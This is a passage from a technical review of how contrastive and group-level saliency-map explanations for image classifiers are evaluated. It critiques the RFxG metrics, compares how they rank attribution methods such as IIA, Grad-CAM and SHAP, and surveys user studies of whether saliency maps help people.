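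The logarithm of p(A) / p(B) would avoid this problem, since hiding the body does not change it. But it can be misleading when both probabilities are tiny. If heavy masking leaves sports car with 0.001 and convertible with 0.0001, the log ratio rises from 0.69 for the intact photo to 2.3, even though both labels are now very unlikely according to the classifier. Elisha and colleagues chose probabilities because they are bounded and easier to interpret, and this example gives that choice some support. Reporting p(A) and p(B) separately would show whether the gap narrowed because p(A) fell, p(B) rose or both fell sharply.

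### Testing a map against the number that produced it

Using the same difference between A and B for the map and the score risks circularity. Some overlap is necessary, because a map meant to explain the difference should be tested on the difference, just as a map of p(A) should be tested on p(A). The score can still expose a bad map, because an attribution method only estimates what will happen when pixels are removed, and the estimate may be wrong. In the Grad-CAM example in the appendix, the overlap is only partial, because the map explains the difference between logits and CCS scores the difference between probabilities.

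A contrastive map has an advantage over a pointwise map on a contrastive test, so its higher score does not show that users needed a contrastive explanation. Comparing methods is more informative when all of them have been adapted to the test in the same way. Elisha and colleagues did this by giving every method a target function suited to the metric. But their CCS results do not include ordinary pointwise maps as a control, so they do not show how much the adaptation helped.

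CDS is more clearly circular. Wang and colleagues optimise their altered photos to lower one logit and preserve the others, then score them with CDS, which rewards the same changes. On ImageNet photos with ResNet50, their method scored 5.96, compared with 4.43 for extremal perturbations (an earlier masking method) and 1.14 for random noise. They attribute the result to explicitly targeting one class while preserving the rest. The comparison shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are better.

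The same could happen to CCS if researchers optimised maps for it. A program could search for the black patches that most effectively change the classifier's answer from sports car to convertible, and those patches might work by imitating a fabric roof. The map would then score very well even if it revealed little about the evidence in the original photo. Scoring the map with a fill not used in the search would partly guard against this.

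A more independent test would use images where the evidence is known. A researcher could build artificial photos in which one feature separates A from B and another is common to both, train a classifier on them, and check whether the map marks only the first feature. Xie and colleagues instead asked students to match unlabelled heat maps to the two competing classes. This does not reuse the contrastive score, but it measures whether people can tell the maps apart, which they could do even if the maps were unfaithful.

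## Questions about groups of classes

A user who asks "Why a dog?" does not care which breed the classifier chose. Suppose part of a photo only shifts probability from malamute to husky, a similar breed. That part helps to answer "Why a husky?" but not "Why a dog?", because it does not change the total probability of the dog classes.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) looked for the visual patterns a network used to choose between huskies and another dog breed. The patterns that supported husky included noses, eyes and pointy ears, which many other dogs also have. The network also relied on grass and the tops of human heads to tell the breeds apart, which the paper treats as a bias because neither affects a dog's breed.

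Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measured how much evidence similar breeds share. They split one network's internal representation of beagle photos into ten recurring patterns, or concepts, and calculated how each one affected the logits of beagle and of a rival breed. Several important concepts raised the logits of both beagle and English foxhound, so much of their effect cancelled out in the difference between the two logits. Less cancelled out with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often. A user who asks "Why a dog?" needs the evidence that cancels out.

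Adding up the probabilities by group in the invented car example gives the same split. The figures for trucks and the less likely cars are new and also invented.

| State of the photo | Sports car | Nine other cars | All ten cars | Trucks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Body hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Roofline hidden | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

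Hiding the roofline moves probability from sports car to convertible, but the total probability for cars stays at 0.95. Hiding the body cuts that total to 0.20. A map for "Why a car?" should therefore highlight the body, not the roofline.

### Making a map for a group

Elisha and colleagues use the sum of a group's class scores as its target function. To contrast two groups, they subtract one group's sum from the other's. If the attribution method is linear in the target function, a group's map is the sum of the maps for its classes.

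A "score" can be a probability or a logit, and the difference matters more for groups than for single classes. In the paper's metrics, f is a softmax probability, but in its Grad-CAM example, f is a logit. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the logit of sports car minus the sum of the logits of nine other cars by 8. A region that raised every logit equally would therefore look like strong evidence against sports car, although it had no effect on the classification. A plain sum of logits also gives ambulance as much weight as convertible, however low the classifier's probability for ambulance is.

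Adding probabilities avoids both problems. Xie and colleagues offer another solution, a logit for the whole group G:

y(G) = log Σ exp y(k), summed over the classes k in G

The difference between two such group logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the groups' total probabilities, so it extends the difference between two class logits to groups. Its gradient weights each class by the class's share of its group's probability, so classes that are unlikely relative to the rest of their group have little effect.

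*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) redesigns the last layers of a classifier so that the maps for several classes add up exactly to the map for the group. For a photo of an Afghan hound, the map for the breed covers only parts of the dog. The sum over all the dog classes covers the whole dog, and the sum over all 1000 ImageNet classes extends onto the background.

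They also tested whether the summed maps were better at locating objects. On bird photos, summing over all 200 species raised their main version's localization score from 52.5 to 65.4, but on ImageNet, summing over hand-picked groups raised it only from 62.5 to 62.8. Like other localization scores, these are weak evidence of faithfulness. The redesign reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74.5% to 70.4%.

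### Which classes belong together

The groups, as for CCS, come from WordNet, which arranges nouns in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. Elisha and colleagues group a class by its WordNet category if that category contains at least five ImageNet classes. Otherwise, they merge the category with neighbouring groups until the merged group has at least five classes. They name a merged group after its parent category if it has a unique one, and otherwise join the names of the original groups.

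Their Car group has ten classes: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance. Most people would probably accept them all as cars. A merged group with a combined name is less convincing, since nobody is likely to ask why a photo belongs to it.

Researchers who want fewer classes commonly combine ImageNet classes in this way, according to the documentation of the robustness software library (*Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*). But WordNet has many levels, and only some of them match the categories people use in conversation.

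When people name an object, they most naturally use what psychologists call the basic or entry level, according to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). To compare networks with people, the study used 16 entry-level categories and added up the network's predictions for the ImageNet classes in each. RFxG uses the same sum to explain a group. Entry-level categories may not suit every user, though. The Merlin user who wanted the answer "wren" was asking for a group broader than a species but narrower than "bird".

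Finding the basic level in WordNet takes human judgement. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) tries to predict it automatically but relies on 518 hand-labelled entries, and attributes the difficulty to the depth of the hierarchy. For *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015), crowd workers sorted the 1000 ImageNet classes and the 860 categories above them into three levels, and the researchers settled some disagreements by hand. This gave 308 basic categories, with an average of just over three classes each. A minimum of five classes per category would therefore force many everyday categories to merge with their neighbours.

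Other researchers set the basic level differently. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls the WordNet hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, and rebuilds part of ImageNet with 20 basic categories, 127 narrower ones and 505 fine classes. There are only 20 basic categories partly because the scheme leaves out branches with fewer than three levels. Vehicle and dog are both basic categories, so "Why a car and not a truck?" compares two kinds of vehicle within one basic category.

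Elisha and colleagues did not ask people whether the RFxG groups match the categories they would use. The groups are a reasonable starting point, but a developer should check them before offering users an explanation of "dog" or "car".

Groups can also come from the classifier. *HCL-FF* (2026) builds a tree by repeatedly merging the classes whose final-layer weights are most alike. *CASE* (2025) averages the gradients of the classes that a network most often confuses with the target class, then removes the component along that average from the target's gradient. Such groups suit the question "Why a husky and not one of the labels you confuse it with?" They are less useful for "Why a dog?" because the user has a word in mind and the classifier's groups may not match any word.

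Another approach is to train a model on broad categories from the start. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses a list of 55 categories, including plant, tool and vehicle, and labels each ImageNet photo with all that apply. A photo can belong to several groups, whereas RFxG assigns each class to one group.

### The three group metrics

All three metrics use the same series of masks as CCS and also take the area under the curve. The formulas below give the value for a single mask. P(G) is the total probability of group G, n(G) is the number of classes in G, and "fall" and "rise" are changes from the intact photo to the masked one.

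The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is for questions such as "Why a car?":

PGS = fall in P(G) / n(G)

Hiding the body lowers the total for the ten cars by 0.75, so the value is 0.075. Hiding the roofline gives 0.

Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is for questions such as "Why a sports car and not other cars?". With A for the predicted class and R for the rest of its group,

CGC = ½ × [fall in p(A) + rise in P(R) / n(R)]

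Hiding the roofline lowers the output for sports car by 0.35 and raises the outputs for the nine other cars by 0.35 in total, an average of 0.039, which gives ½ × (0.35 + 0.039), or 0.194. Hiding the body lowers the output for sports car by 0.50 and the outputs for the nine other cars by 0.25 in total, an average of 0.028, which gives ½ × (0.50 − 0.028), or 0.236.

The body scores higher than the roofline, although the roofline distinguishes the sports car from other cars. This happens because the formula divides the rivals' gain by nine but counts all of the sports car's loss. Without the division, the roofline would score 0.35 and the body 0.125. For a large group, CGC is close to half the fall in p(A), which makes it much like an ordinary deletion test.

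CGC can therefore conflict with the target function that Elisha and colleagues propose for the same question, which is the score of A minus the summed scores of the other classes in its group. If the scores are probabilities, removing the roofline lowers this difference by 0.70 and removing the body lowers it by 0.25. A map that explained the target function perfectly would rank the roofline first, and it could score worse on CGC than a map that ranked the body first.

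The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) is for questions such as "Why a car and not a truck?". With H for the second group,

CGS = ½ × [fall in P(G) / n(G) + rise in P(H) / n(H)]

If the truck group has five classes, hiding the body gives ½ × (0.75/10 + 0.25/5), or 0.0625, and hiding the roofline gives 0. The ranking is correct in this case, but probability gained by trucks counts twice as much as probability lost by cars, because the truck group has half as many classes.

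### Possible values and published values

Elisha and colleagues do not give the range of these metrics, but it can be calculated from the printed formulas. A group's total probability can fall by at most 1, and each group has at least five classes, so PGS cannot exceed 1/5, or 0.2. CGS is the average of two terms with that same limit, so it cannot exceed 0.2 either. CGC is highest when A falls from 1 to 0 and four rivals gain all of it, which gives ½ × (1 + ¼), or 0.625. These limits also hold for the area under each metric's curve over masks from 10% to 90%, because that area cannot be larger than the curve's highest value.

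The maximum possible PGS falls as groups get larger. PGS cannot exceed 0.1 for the ten cars, and if ImageNet's 116 dog classes formed one group, its maximum would be below 0.009. An average PGS over many photos therefore depends on the size of their groups as well as the quality of the maps.

The published scores are too large to be raw values, and the tables do not state a unit. The comparison below assumes hundredths.

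| Metric | Highest possible value, in hundredths | Published scores |
|---|---|---|
| PGS | 20 | 26.3 to 46.6 |
| CGS | 20 | 20.4 to 36.5 |
| CGC | 62.5 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

Even the worst attribution method has PGS and CGS values above the limit. If the researchers added the probabilities in each group instead of averaging them, both sets of scores would be possible. A PGS of 46 would then mean that the group's total probability fell by 0.46 on average.

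That would not explain why CGC is so low. As printed, a CGC of 0.05 implies that the predicted class probably lost little more than 0.1 on average, even though the masks covered up to 90% of the photo. Treating each 10% step as one unit wide in the area calculation would also raise the limits but make the low CGC scores even harder to explain. The scale remains unexplained, so the sizes of scores on different metrics cannot be compared.

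### Are group-level explanations easier?

Elisha and colleagues find that PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC for nearly all methods and networks, and infer that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups than for individual classes. They also suggest that CCS is higher than CGC because it may be easier to contrast a class with one alternative than with its whole group.

The scores do not support this idea, though it is plausible because similar classes share many visual features. Removing the roofline changes the gap between sports car and convertible by 0.70, while CGC is 0.194. The photo and the mask are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the formulas.

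A common scale would not be enough, because a group's probability usually starts higher and can fall further. The ten cars start at 0.95 and the sports car at 0.60, so even a poor map could produce a larger fall for the group. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports that a network trained on broad classes such as bird and boat hardly ever confused them. Deciding between groups may well be easier for a classifier, but that does not make a saliency map of the decision more faithful.

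Visser and colleagues found a better way to compare levels of the hierarchy. They removed the two concepts that mattered most to a contrast such as beagle against English foxhound and recorded two changes, ignoring their signs. F is the change in the difference between the two class logits. H is the change in the difference between a group logit, such as that of all dogs, and the logit of everything outside the group. They calculated group logits with the same formula as Xie and colleagues, so both changes are in the same units. Their specificity score is

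specificity = F / (F + H)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A value of 0.5 means that removing the concepts affected both differences equally.

With beagle as the target and foxhound as the foil, specificity was lower when the group was dogs or carnivores, because removing the concepts also removed evidence for those groups. Specificity tended to rise for broader groups and for foils further from the beagle in WordNet. Visser and colleagues found the same tendency across 12 target classes. The rise for distant foils is partly to be expected, since less of the evidence for beagle cancels out when the foil is not a dog.

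The score measures how specific a contrastive explanation is, so it does not test whether group-level maps are more faithful. Using logarithms would put the results in the same units but would not make that comparison fair. In the car example, hiding the body lowers the log ratio of cars to trucks by 4.2, while hiding the roofline lowers the log ratio of sports car to convertible by 1.6, although each is the right region for its question. A fairer test would also score a random map on each question, then measure each attribution method's improvement over that map as a fraction of the best achievable improvement.

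## Whether the new metrics change the ranking of methods

The RFxG metrics use different scales, but each still ranks attribution methods. The mismatch matters to a developer choosing a method only if that ranking differs from the one a deletion test gives.

### The experiment

Elisha and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and ViT-Small. They used photos from ImageNet and from two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and PASCAL VOC. For COCO and VOC, they left out photos of classes with no ImageNet counterpart, such as horse and person, and treated ViT-Base's top prediction as the correct label.

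They applied five attribution methods to the convolutional networks:

- Grad-CAM.
- Score-CAM, which uses the network's internal grids as masks and records the class score under each one.
- Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photo.
- SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels by a rule from game theory.
- Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends the idea behind IG to several layers inside the network.

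For the transformers, Elisha and colleagues again used IIA, along with a version of Grad-CAM and three methods that trace attention between patches: Attention Rollout, Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability. They count ten methods in their abstract, but IIA is in both groups, so there are nine different methods.

Class B was again the runner-up within A's WordNet group, and the masks were filled with black. Elisha and colleagues give no figures for their runs with other fills. They call their comparisons statistically significant but give no margins of error.

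### Deletion compared with the contrastive score

The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with each method's rank in brackets. Deletion is the single-class test, while CCS and CDROP are contrastive.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | CCS (higher is better) | CDROP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 (1) | 25.07 (1) | 7.85 (3) |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 (2) | 22.10 (3) | 8.40 (1) |
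| Grad-CAM | 14.73 (3) | 22.64 (2) | 8.15 (2) |
| IG | 18.45 (4) | 13.48 (5) | 7.54 (4) |
| SHAP | 20.29 (5) | 15.91 (4) | 5.63 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With d for the difference between a method's two ranks and n for the number of methods,

correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

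IIA ranks first under both deletion and CCS, while the other four methods swap places in two neighbouring pairs, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. With only five methods, two random orders would agree at least this well about once in 15 tries. But the same two orders appear on both convolutional networks and all three photo datasets, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. Elisha and colleagues give no deletion scores for the transformers.

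The swap between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM means little, because their deletion scores are only 0.14 apart. In the other, larger swap, IG beats SHAP by 1.84 on deletion but loses by 2.43 on CCS, so someone choosing between only these two would choose differently depending on the test. Among all five methods, IIA ranks first on both tests.

The four RFxG metrics also agree closely with one another. On the transformers, they rank the five methods identically for every network and photo collection. On the convolutional networks, 23 of the 24 rankings are the same. The exception is PGS for ConvNeXt-Base on COCO, where Score-CAM is slightly ahead of Grad-CAM. In these results, the best method for "Why a car?" is also the best for "Why a sports car and not a convertible?"

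Elisha and colleagues conclude that their results confirm that "current pointwise-centric metrics are insufficient". The rankings give this conclusion little support, because a developer who used only the deletion test would have picked the same top-ranked method.

The agreement may be partly due to the choice of class B, which had no minimum probability. When p(B) stays close to zero, CCS, like CAUC, is almost an ordinary deletion test. This may have happened often, since among the bird photos on which Eriksson and colleagues found the second class below 0.1, its average probability was only 0.01. Elisha and colleagues do not report how often B's probability was close to A's. The rankings might differ more on photos where it was.

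IIA's lead also needs independent confirmation, since three of the four RFxG authors (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein) helped develop IIA, and researchers tend to know best how to run their own method. The team did use default settings for every method, and IIA also won on deletion, a metric other researchers designed, so the new metrics alone don't explain its success.

### IIA's third place on CDROP

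IIA ranks third on CDROP with both convolutional networks on all three photo collections. Elisha and colleagues call this surprising and inconsistent with how focused IIA's maps look. They suggest that CDROP may not reflect the strengths of focused maps, particularly when it penalises sparse ones, and cite the result as an argument for their own metrics.

CDROP has no such penalty, because it corrects for size only when a map's salient pixels exceed 5% of the photo. A focused map could still be at a disadvantage, since hiding fewer pixels usually does less damage. The paper does not report how many salient pixels IIA's maps had, so it is unclear whether this happened to IIA.

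The results of Xie and colleagues are evidence against a general bias, because the RISE maps in their comparison had the fewest salient pixels and the highest CDROP.

A simpler explanation is that the metrics disagree. CDROP and CCS are both meant for the same kind of question, but their rank correlation with each other is only 0.5. Each correlates more strongly with deletion (0.7 for CDROP and 0.8 for CCS), which does not depend on the question. The two remaining older metrics, CAUC and CDS, rank the methods exactly as deletion does in all six combinations of convolutional network and photo collection.

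Elisha and colleagues treat IIA's "overall superiority" as a reason to doubt CDROP, but part of the evidence for it comes from the metrics they want to defend. Someone who trusted CDROP could use the same table to argue that CCS overrates IIA. Artificial photos with known evidence could be used to decide between the two metrics.

### The missing control

Elisha and colleagues adapted every method to the question before scoring it on the RFxG metrics, so they never show an ordinary pointwise map failing a contrastive test. Such a failure would be the most direct evidence for the claim that users get the wrong explanation when they ask a contrastive question. They also do not specify which maps they used for CAUC, CDROP and CDS. If the maps were pointwise, it is less surprising that two of these metrics ranked the methods in the same order as the deletion metric.

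The missing experiment would be cheap, since one run of the classifier gives both p(A) and p(B):

1. Choose photos on which B is a close rival to A, and a separate set on which it is not.
2. With each attribution method, make a pointwise map for A and a contrastive map for A over B, keeping all other settings the same.
3. Hide the pixels in the order each map gives, with the same masks for every map, and record p(A) and p(B) at each step.
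4. Calculate how far p(A) falls and how far the gap between p(A) and p(B) falls.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a random map and an edge detector.

If the user's question matters, the pointwise maps should do better on the fall in p(A), and the contrastive maps should do better on the fall in the gap. The invented sports car photo shows this pattern, with the body mattering more to p(A) and the roofline more to the gap. If the pointwise maps did just as well on the gap, adapting them would bring little benefit, at least by this measure.

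The same data would also show whether the ranking of methods changes. Contrastive maps could beat pointwise maps for every method without changing which method is best, in which case a developer would have to change the target function but not the method. Using identical masks also matters for explaining why IG and SHAP swap ranks, because differences between the two tests other than the question could cause the swap.

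### Evidence from other experiments

Xie and colleagues ran half of this control in 2023 by scoring pointwise and contrastive maps on the same contrastive metrics. The table shows average CDROP scores, in hundredths, for ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photos. The one-stage versions compare a class with all the other top classes at once, without finding the object first.

| Type of map | Grad-CAM | RISE |
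|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 6.84 | 8.19 |
| One-stage contrast, by subtraction | 7.01 | 8.35 |
| One-stage contrast, by multiplication | 5.22 | 7.01 |
| Two-stage contrast | 8.21 | 8.97 |

The two-stage maps beat the pointwise maps with both methods, and did so on GoogleNet and on CAUC as well. This is the clearest evidence that a pointwise map can be a worse answer to a contrastive question. Simple subtraction helped much less. Making a map contrastive does not guarantee a better one, since the multiplication version, which combines a class's map with the inverse of its rivals' map, had a lower CDROP than the pointwise map in every case.

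The choice of attribution method mattered about as much as the question. Pointwise RISE maps scored almost the same as two-stage Grad-CAM maps on ResNet50, and slightly higher on GoogleNet (7.68 against 7.64). RISE beat Grad-CAM in every row, so their order did not depend on the type of map. Because this comparison used only contrastive scores, it cannot show whether the contrastive maps would have done worse on an ordinary deletion test.

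LIME's ranking relative to Grad-CAM may change under the new metrics. The two methods had nearly equal deletion scores in the original RISE paper, but as the basis for two-stage maps, LIME had a CDROP of only 4.89, compared with 8.01 for Grad-CAM. The deletion and CDROP figures come from different papers with different settings, so they are only weak evidence of a change.

The blurring test by Wang and Wang provides stronger evidence. It included a second attribution method, Linear Approximation, which resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies each grid cell by its own gradient instead of the grid's average gradient. The table shows the relative probability of the second most likely class when only the pixels marked as evidence for that class stay sharp. Higher values are better.

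| Photos | Linear Approximation, logit map | Grad-CAM, logit map | Linear Approximation, weighted contrast | Grad-CAM, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft | 0.627 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.826 |
| Food | 0.696 | 0.669 | 0.838 | 0.888 |
| Flowers | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.746 | 0.805 |
| Cars | 0.574 | 0.552 | 0.765 | 0.830 |

Linear Approximation ranks first on all five sets of photos with pointwise maps of the logit, but Grad-CAM ranks first on all five with contrastive maps. The same reversal occurs when the hidden pixels are black or have the average colour. Eriksson and colleagues also found it for birds, where Linear Approximation scored 0.560 against Grad-CAM's 0.461 with logit maps, but 0.738 against 0.759 with weighted contrast.

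The test is the same throughout, so the reversal comes from the maps. A developer who used a contrastive test on standard pointwise maps could therefore pick the wrong method for making contrastive maps, which supports Elisha and colleagues' decision to adapt every method first. But the result covers only two closely related methods on one type of network, and it does not extend to the most likely class, where Grad-CAM is generally ahead with both kinds of map.

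Wang and Wang's experiment, which changed photos very slightly, comes close to the full control. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated it, changes based on the logit map or on mean contrast raised the logit, while those based on weighted or max contrast raised the probability. The best map therefore depended on which number they measured. This is expected, because a gradient is by definition the direction in which a number rises fastest. The result confirms that the two target functions differ, but it does not show how much the difference matters when large regions of a photo are removed.

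Some evidence points in the other direction. Wang and colleagues report that their counterfactual method outperformed earlier ones on insertion and deletion as well as on CDS. If so, one method can lead on both a single-class test and a test designed for contrastive explanations, as IIA did. However, the CDS result is weak evidence because the metric is circular.

Newer work has not yet settled the matter. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, so there has been little time for replications. *ConEx* (2026), which proposes concept-based saliency maps, cites it but does not test its rankings. *CASE* tests its own contrastive method on convolutional networks but leaves out two earlier ones, contrastive LRP and the method of Xie and colleagues, because they work differently. It acknowledges that a more complete comparison would need all the methods to use the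 same network, photos, layer and way of hiding pixels.

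## Testing whether explanations help people

An attribution method can do well on every automatic score and still be of no use to anyone. Researchers can test whether it helps by giving people a task that stands for something users want to do, such as deciding whether to believe a label, and comparing how well they do it with and without a saliency map. Such studies used to be uncommon. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) wrote in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* that hundreds of papers had proposed, discussed or used these methods, but that researchers had tested most of the methods only with automatic scores.

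A usefulness study needs a comparison group that sees no attribution maps, because people can often do much of the task from the photo alone. Some studies also include a group that sees maps unrelated to the classifier, because any map may make people pay more attention. If the unrelated maps help as much as the real ones, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

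People who understand a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new photo. This task corresponds to the question "What does it rely on in general?", which the designers at IBM considered important to people who check or adjust a system.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. Before each prediction, participants looked at 12 similar training photos, including some on which the network had made mistakes. Half of the participants also saw LRP saliency maps for these 12 photos. Nobody saw a map for the photo they were making a prediction about.

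Participants who saw maps answered correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photos, that is less than one extra correct answer per person. Seeing the network's scores for its top ten classes made no significant difference.

Even with maps, participants did not understand the network well. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photos, so someone who predicted a detection every time would have scored 71%. Four of those ten detections were false. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. They did worst on the animals it missed, predicting only 36.7% of them correctly. Maps for missed animals highlight very little, so they don't show what the network failed to find.

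The maps did affect what participants noticed. Those who saw them mentioned a horse's legs, outline and tail more often, and the background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this focus could be misleading, because lighting and contrast may also influence the network but cannot be attributed to particular pixels.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment of this kind, with three scenarios and about 240 participants in each. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photos. Six groups saw saliency maps while studying, each group's from a different attribution method. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of eye-catching areas that did not depend on the network. No group saw maps for the new photos.

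The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps and combined the results of the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. Asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no map.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the photo) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
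| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky scenario, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and the user wanted to know whether it relied on something it shouldn't. In the last round, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's labels, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. Half of the photos were ones the network got wrong, so knowing what a husky looks like was not enough to predict its answers.

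The leaves came from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The user wants to know what the network has learned, much like the Merlin users who hoped to learn how to identify birds. Three methods helped slightly.

In the fox scenario, the user wants to understand the network's mistakes. The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped participants predict which label the network would choose. Colin and colleagues suspect that, as with the spoonbill's highlighted neck, the maps show where to look but not what to look for. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each scenario, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This result fits their explanation, but it is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

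Predicting the network's label for a fox is close to asking "Why a kit fox and not a red fox?" None of the six methods was designed to answer such contrastive questions. A contrastive map might have highlighted the decisive region more reliably, but it would still have shown only where that region was.

### Deciding whether to believe a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied the question "Should I believe this label?", which birdwatchers and clinicians raised in interviews but RFxG does not include. They recruited 320 members of the public. About half judged photos from all of ImageNet, and the rest judged photos of dog breeds. Participants saw a photo, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. The control group saw only these, while each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation.

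Two groups saw saliency maps from either Grad-CAM or extremal perturbations. A third group saw maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photo and ignores the classifier. The last group saw three training photos from the predicted class, chosen because the network represents them similarly to the new photo. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
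|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, participants' performance did not differ significantly across the three kinds of map, so they did about as well with a map unrelated to the classifier as with a real one. On dog breeds, participants did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation maps or training photos than with the confidence score alone.

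These figures come from a deliberately difficult set. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photos, and the researchers had altered half of those slightly to fool it. They also calculated results for unaltered photos, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. On ImageNet, accepting labels above a fixed confidence threshold, with no human involved, was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached up to 88.8%. But the maps that did not depend on the classifier gave a similar improvement, so it is doubtful that the explanation was responsible. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the threshold.

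Training photos probably helped on ImageNet because users could make the comparison themselves. When the network labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, the photos of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Users could thus implicitly answer a contrastive question. This works only if they can see the difference, and most people cannot tell similar dog breeds apart.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw training photos averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small to prove much, but the result gives no reason to think maps work better for experts.

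### The same maps with two different questions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a network that adds up the evidence from small patches of the photo. The other two methods match parts of the photo to examples from training.

In the main task, participants saw a photo and four explanations, one for each of four possible classes, and picked the class they thought was correct. For the two heat map methods, they also picked the class they thought the network had predicted. The researchers left out the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds or everyday objects. They did not include a group without explanations, because it would have had no basis for choosing, and instead compared the results with the 25%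 expected from guessing.

Picking the correct class represents the question of what to believe. Picking the network's class is closer to a contrastive question, because participants have to work out what sets that class apart from three rivals. When the network is right, both tasks have the same answer, and participants did about equally well on them. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, for example, they scored 71.2% and 69.2%. The table shows the results for photos the network got wrong, where the two answers differ.

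| Maps and photos | Picked the correct class | Picked the network's class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 26.0% | 34.0% |

When the network misclassified a bird, participants using Grad-CAM maps identified the class it had predicted about twice as often as the correct class. The difference of 27 percentage points is large compared with the standard error of each average, which was only 3 or 4 points with 50 participants. The result makes sense because the maps show what the network based its wrong prediction on. The four maps gave participants some help in identifying the predicted class, but participants did no better than guessing when identifying the correct one.

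The other rows show little or no such difference. BagNet's result is surprising because it always predicts the class with the strongest heat map, so participants only had to pick the reddest one. They did so only 50.4% of the time, even for birds that BagNet classified correctly. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes probably look too similar. Eriksson and colleagues had the same problem with their maps of logits for two bird species.

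This is the closest any of these studies comes to changing the question while keeping the explanation fixed. It supports the idea that a map's value depends on the question, at least for one method and one set of photos. But all the maps were pointwise, so it does not show that contrastive maps would have been better. Xie and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the maps, and they report that people did better with contrastive ones. Akula and colleagues varied the question in their study of video explanations, but they recorded which answers students chose, not whether the answers helped them do anything.

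A study would have to test each kind of question with each kind of map to show that people do worse when the map explains the wrong number. None of these studies did, and none asked people about a group of classes, such as why the network classified an animal as a dog.

### Preference, persuasion and performance

People may like an explanation, find it convincing or do better with it, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

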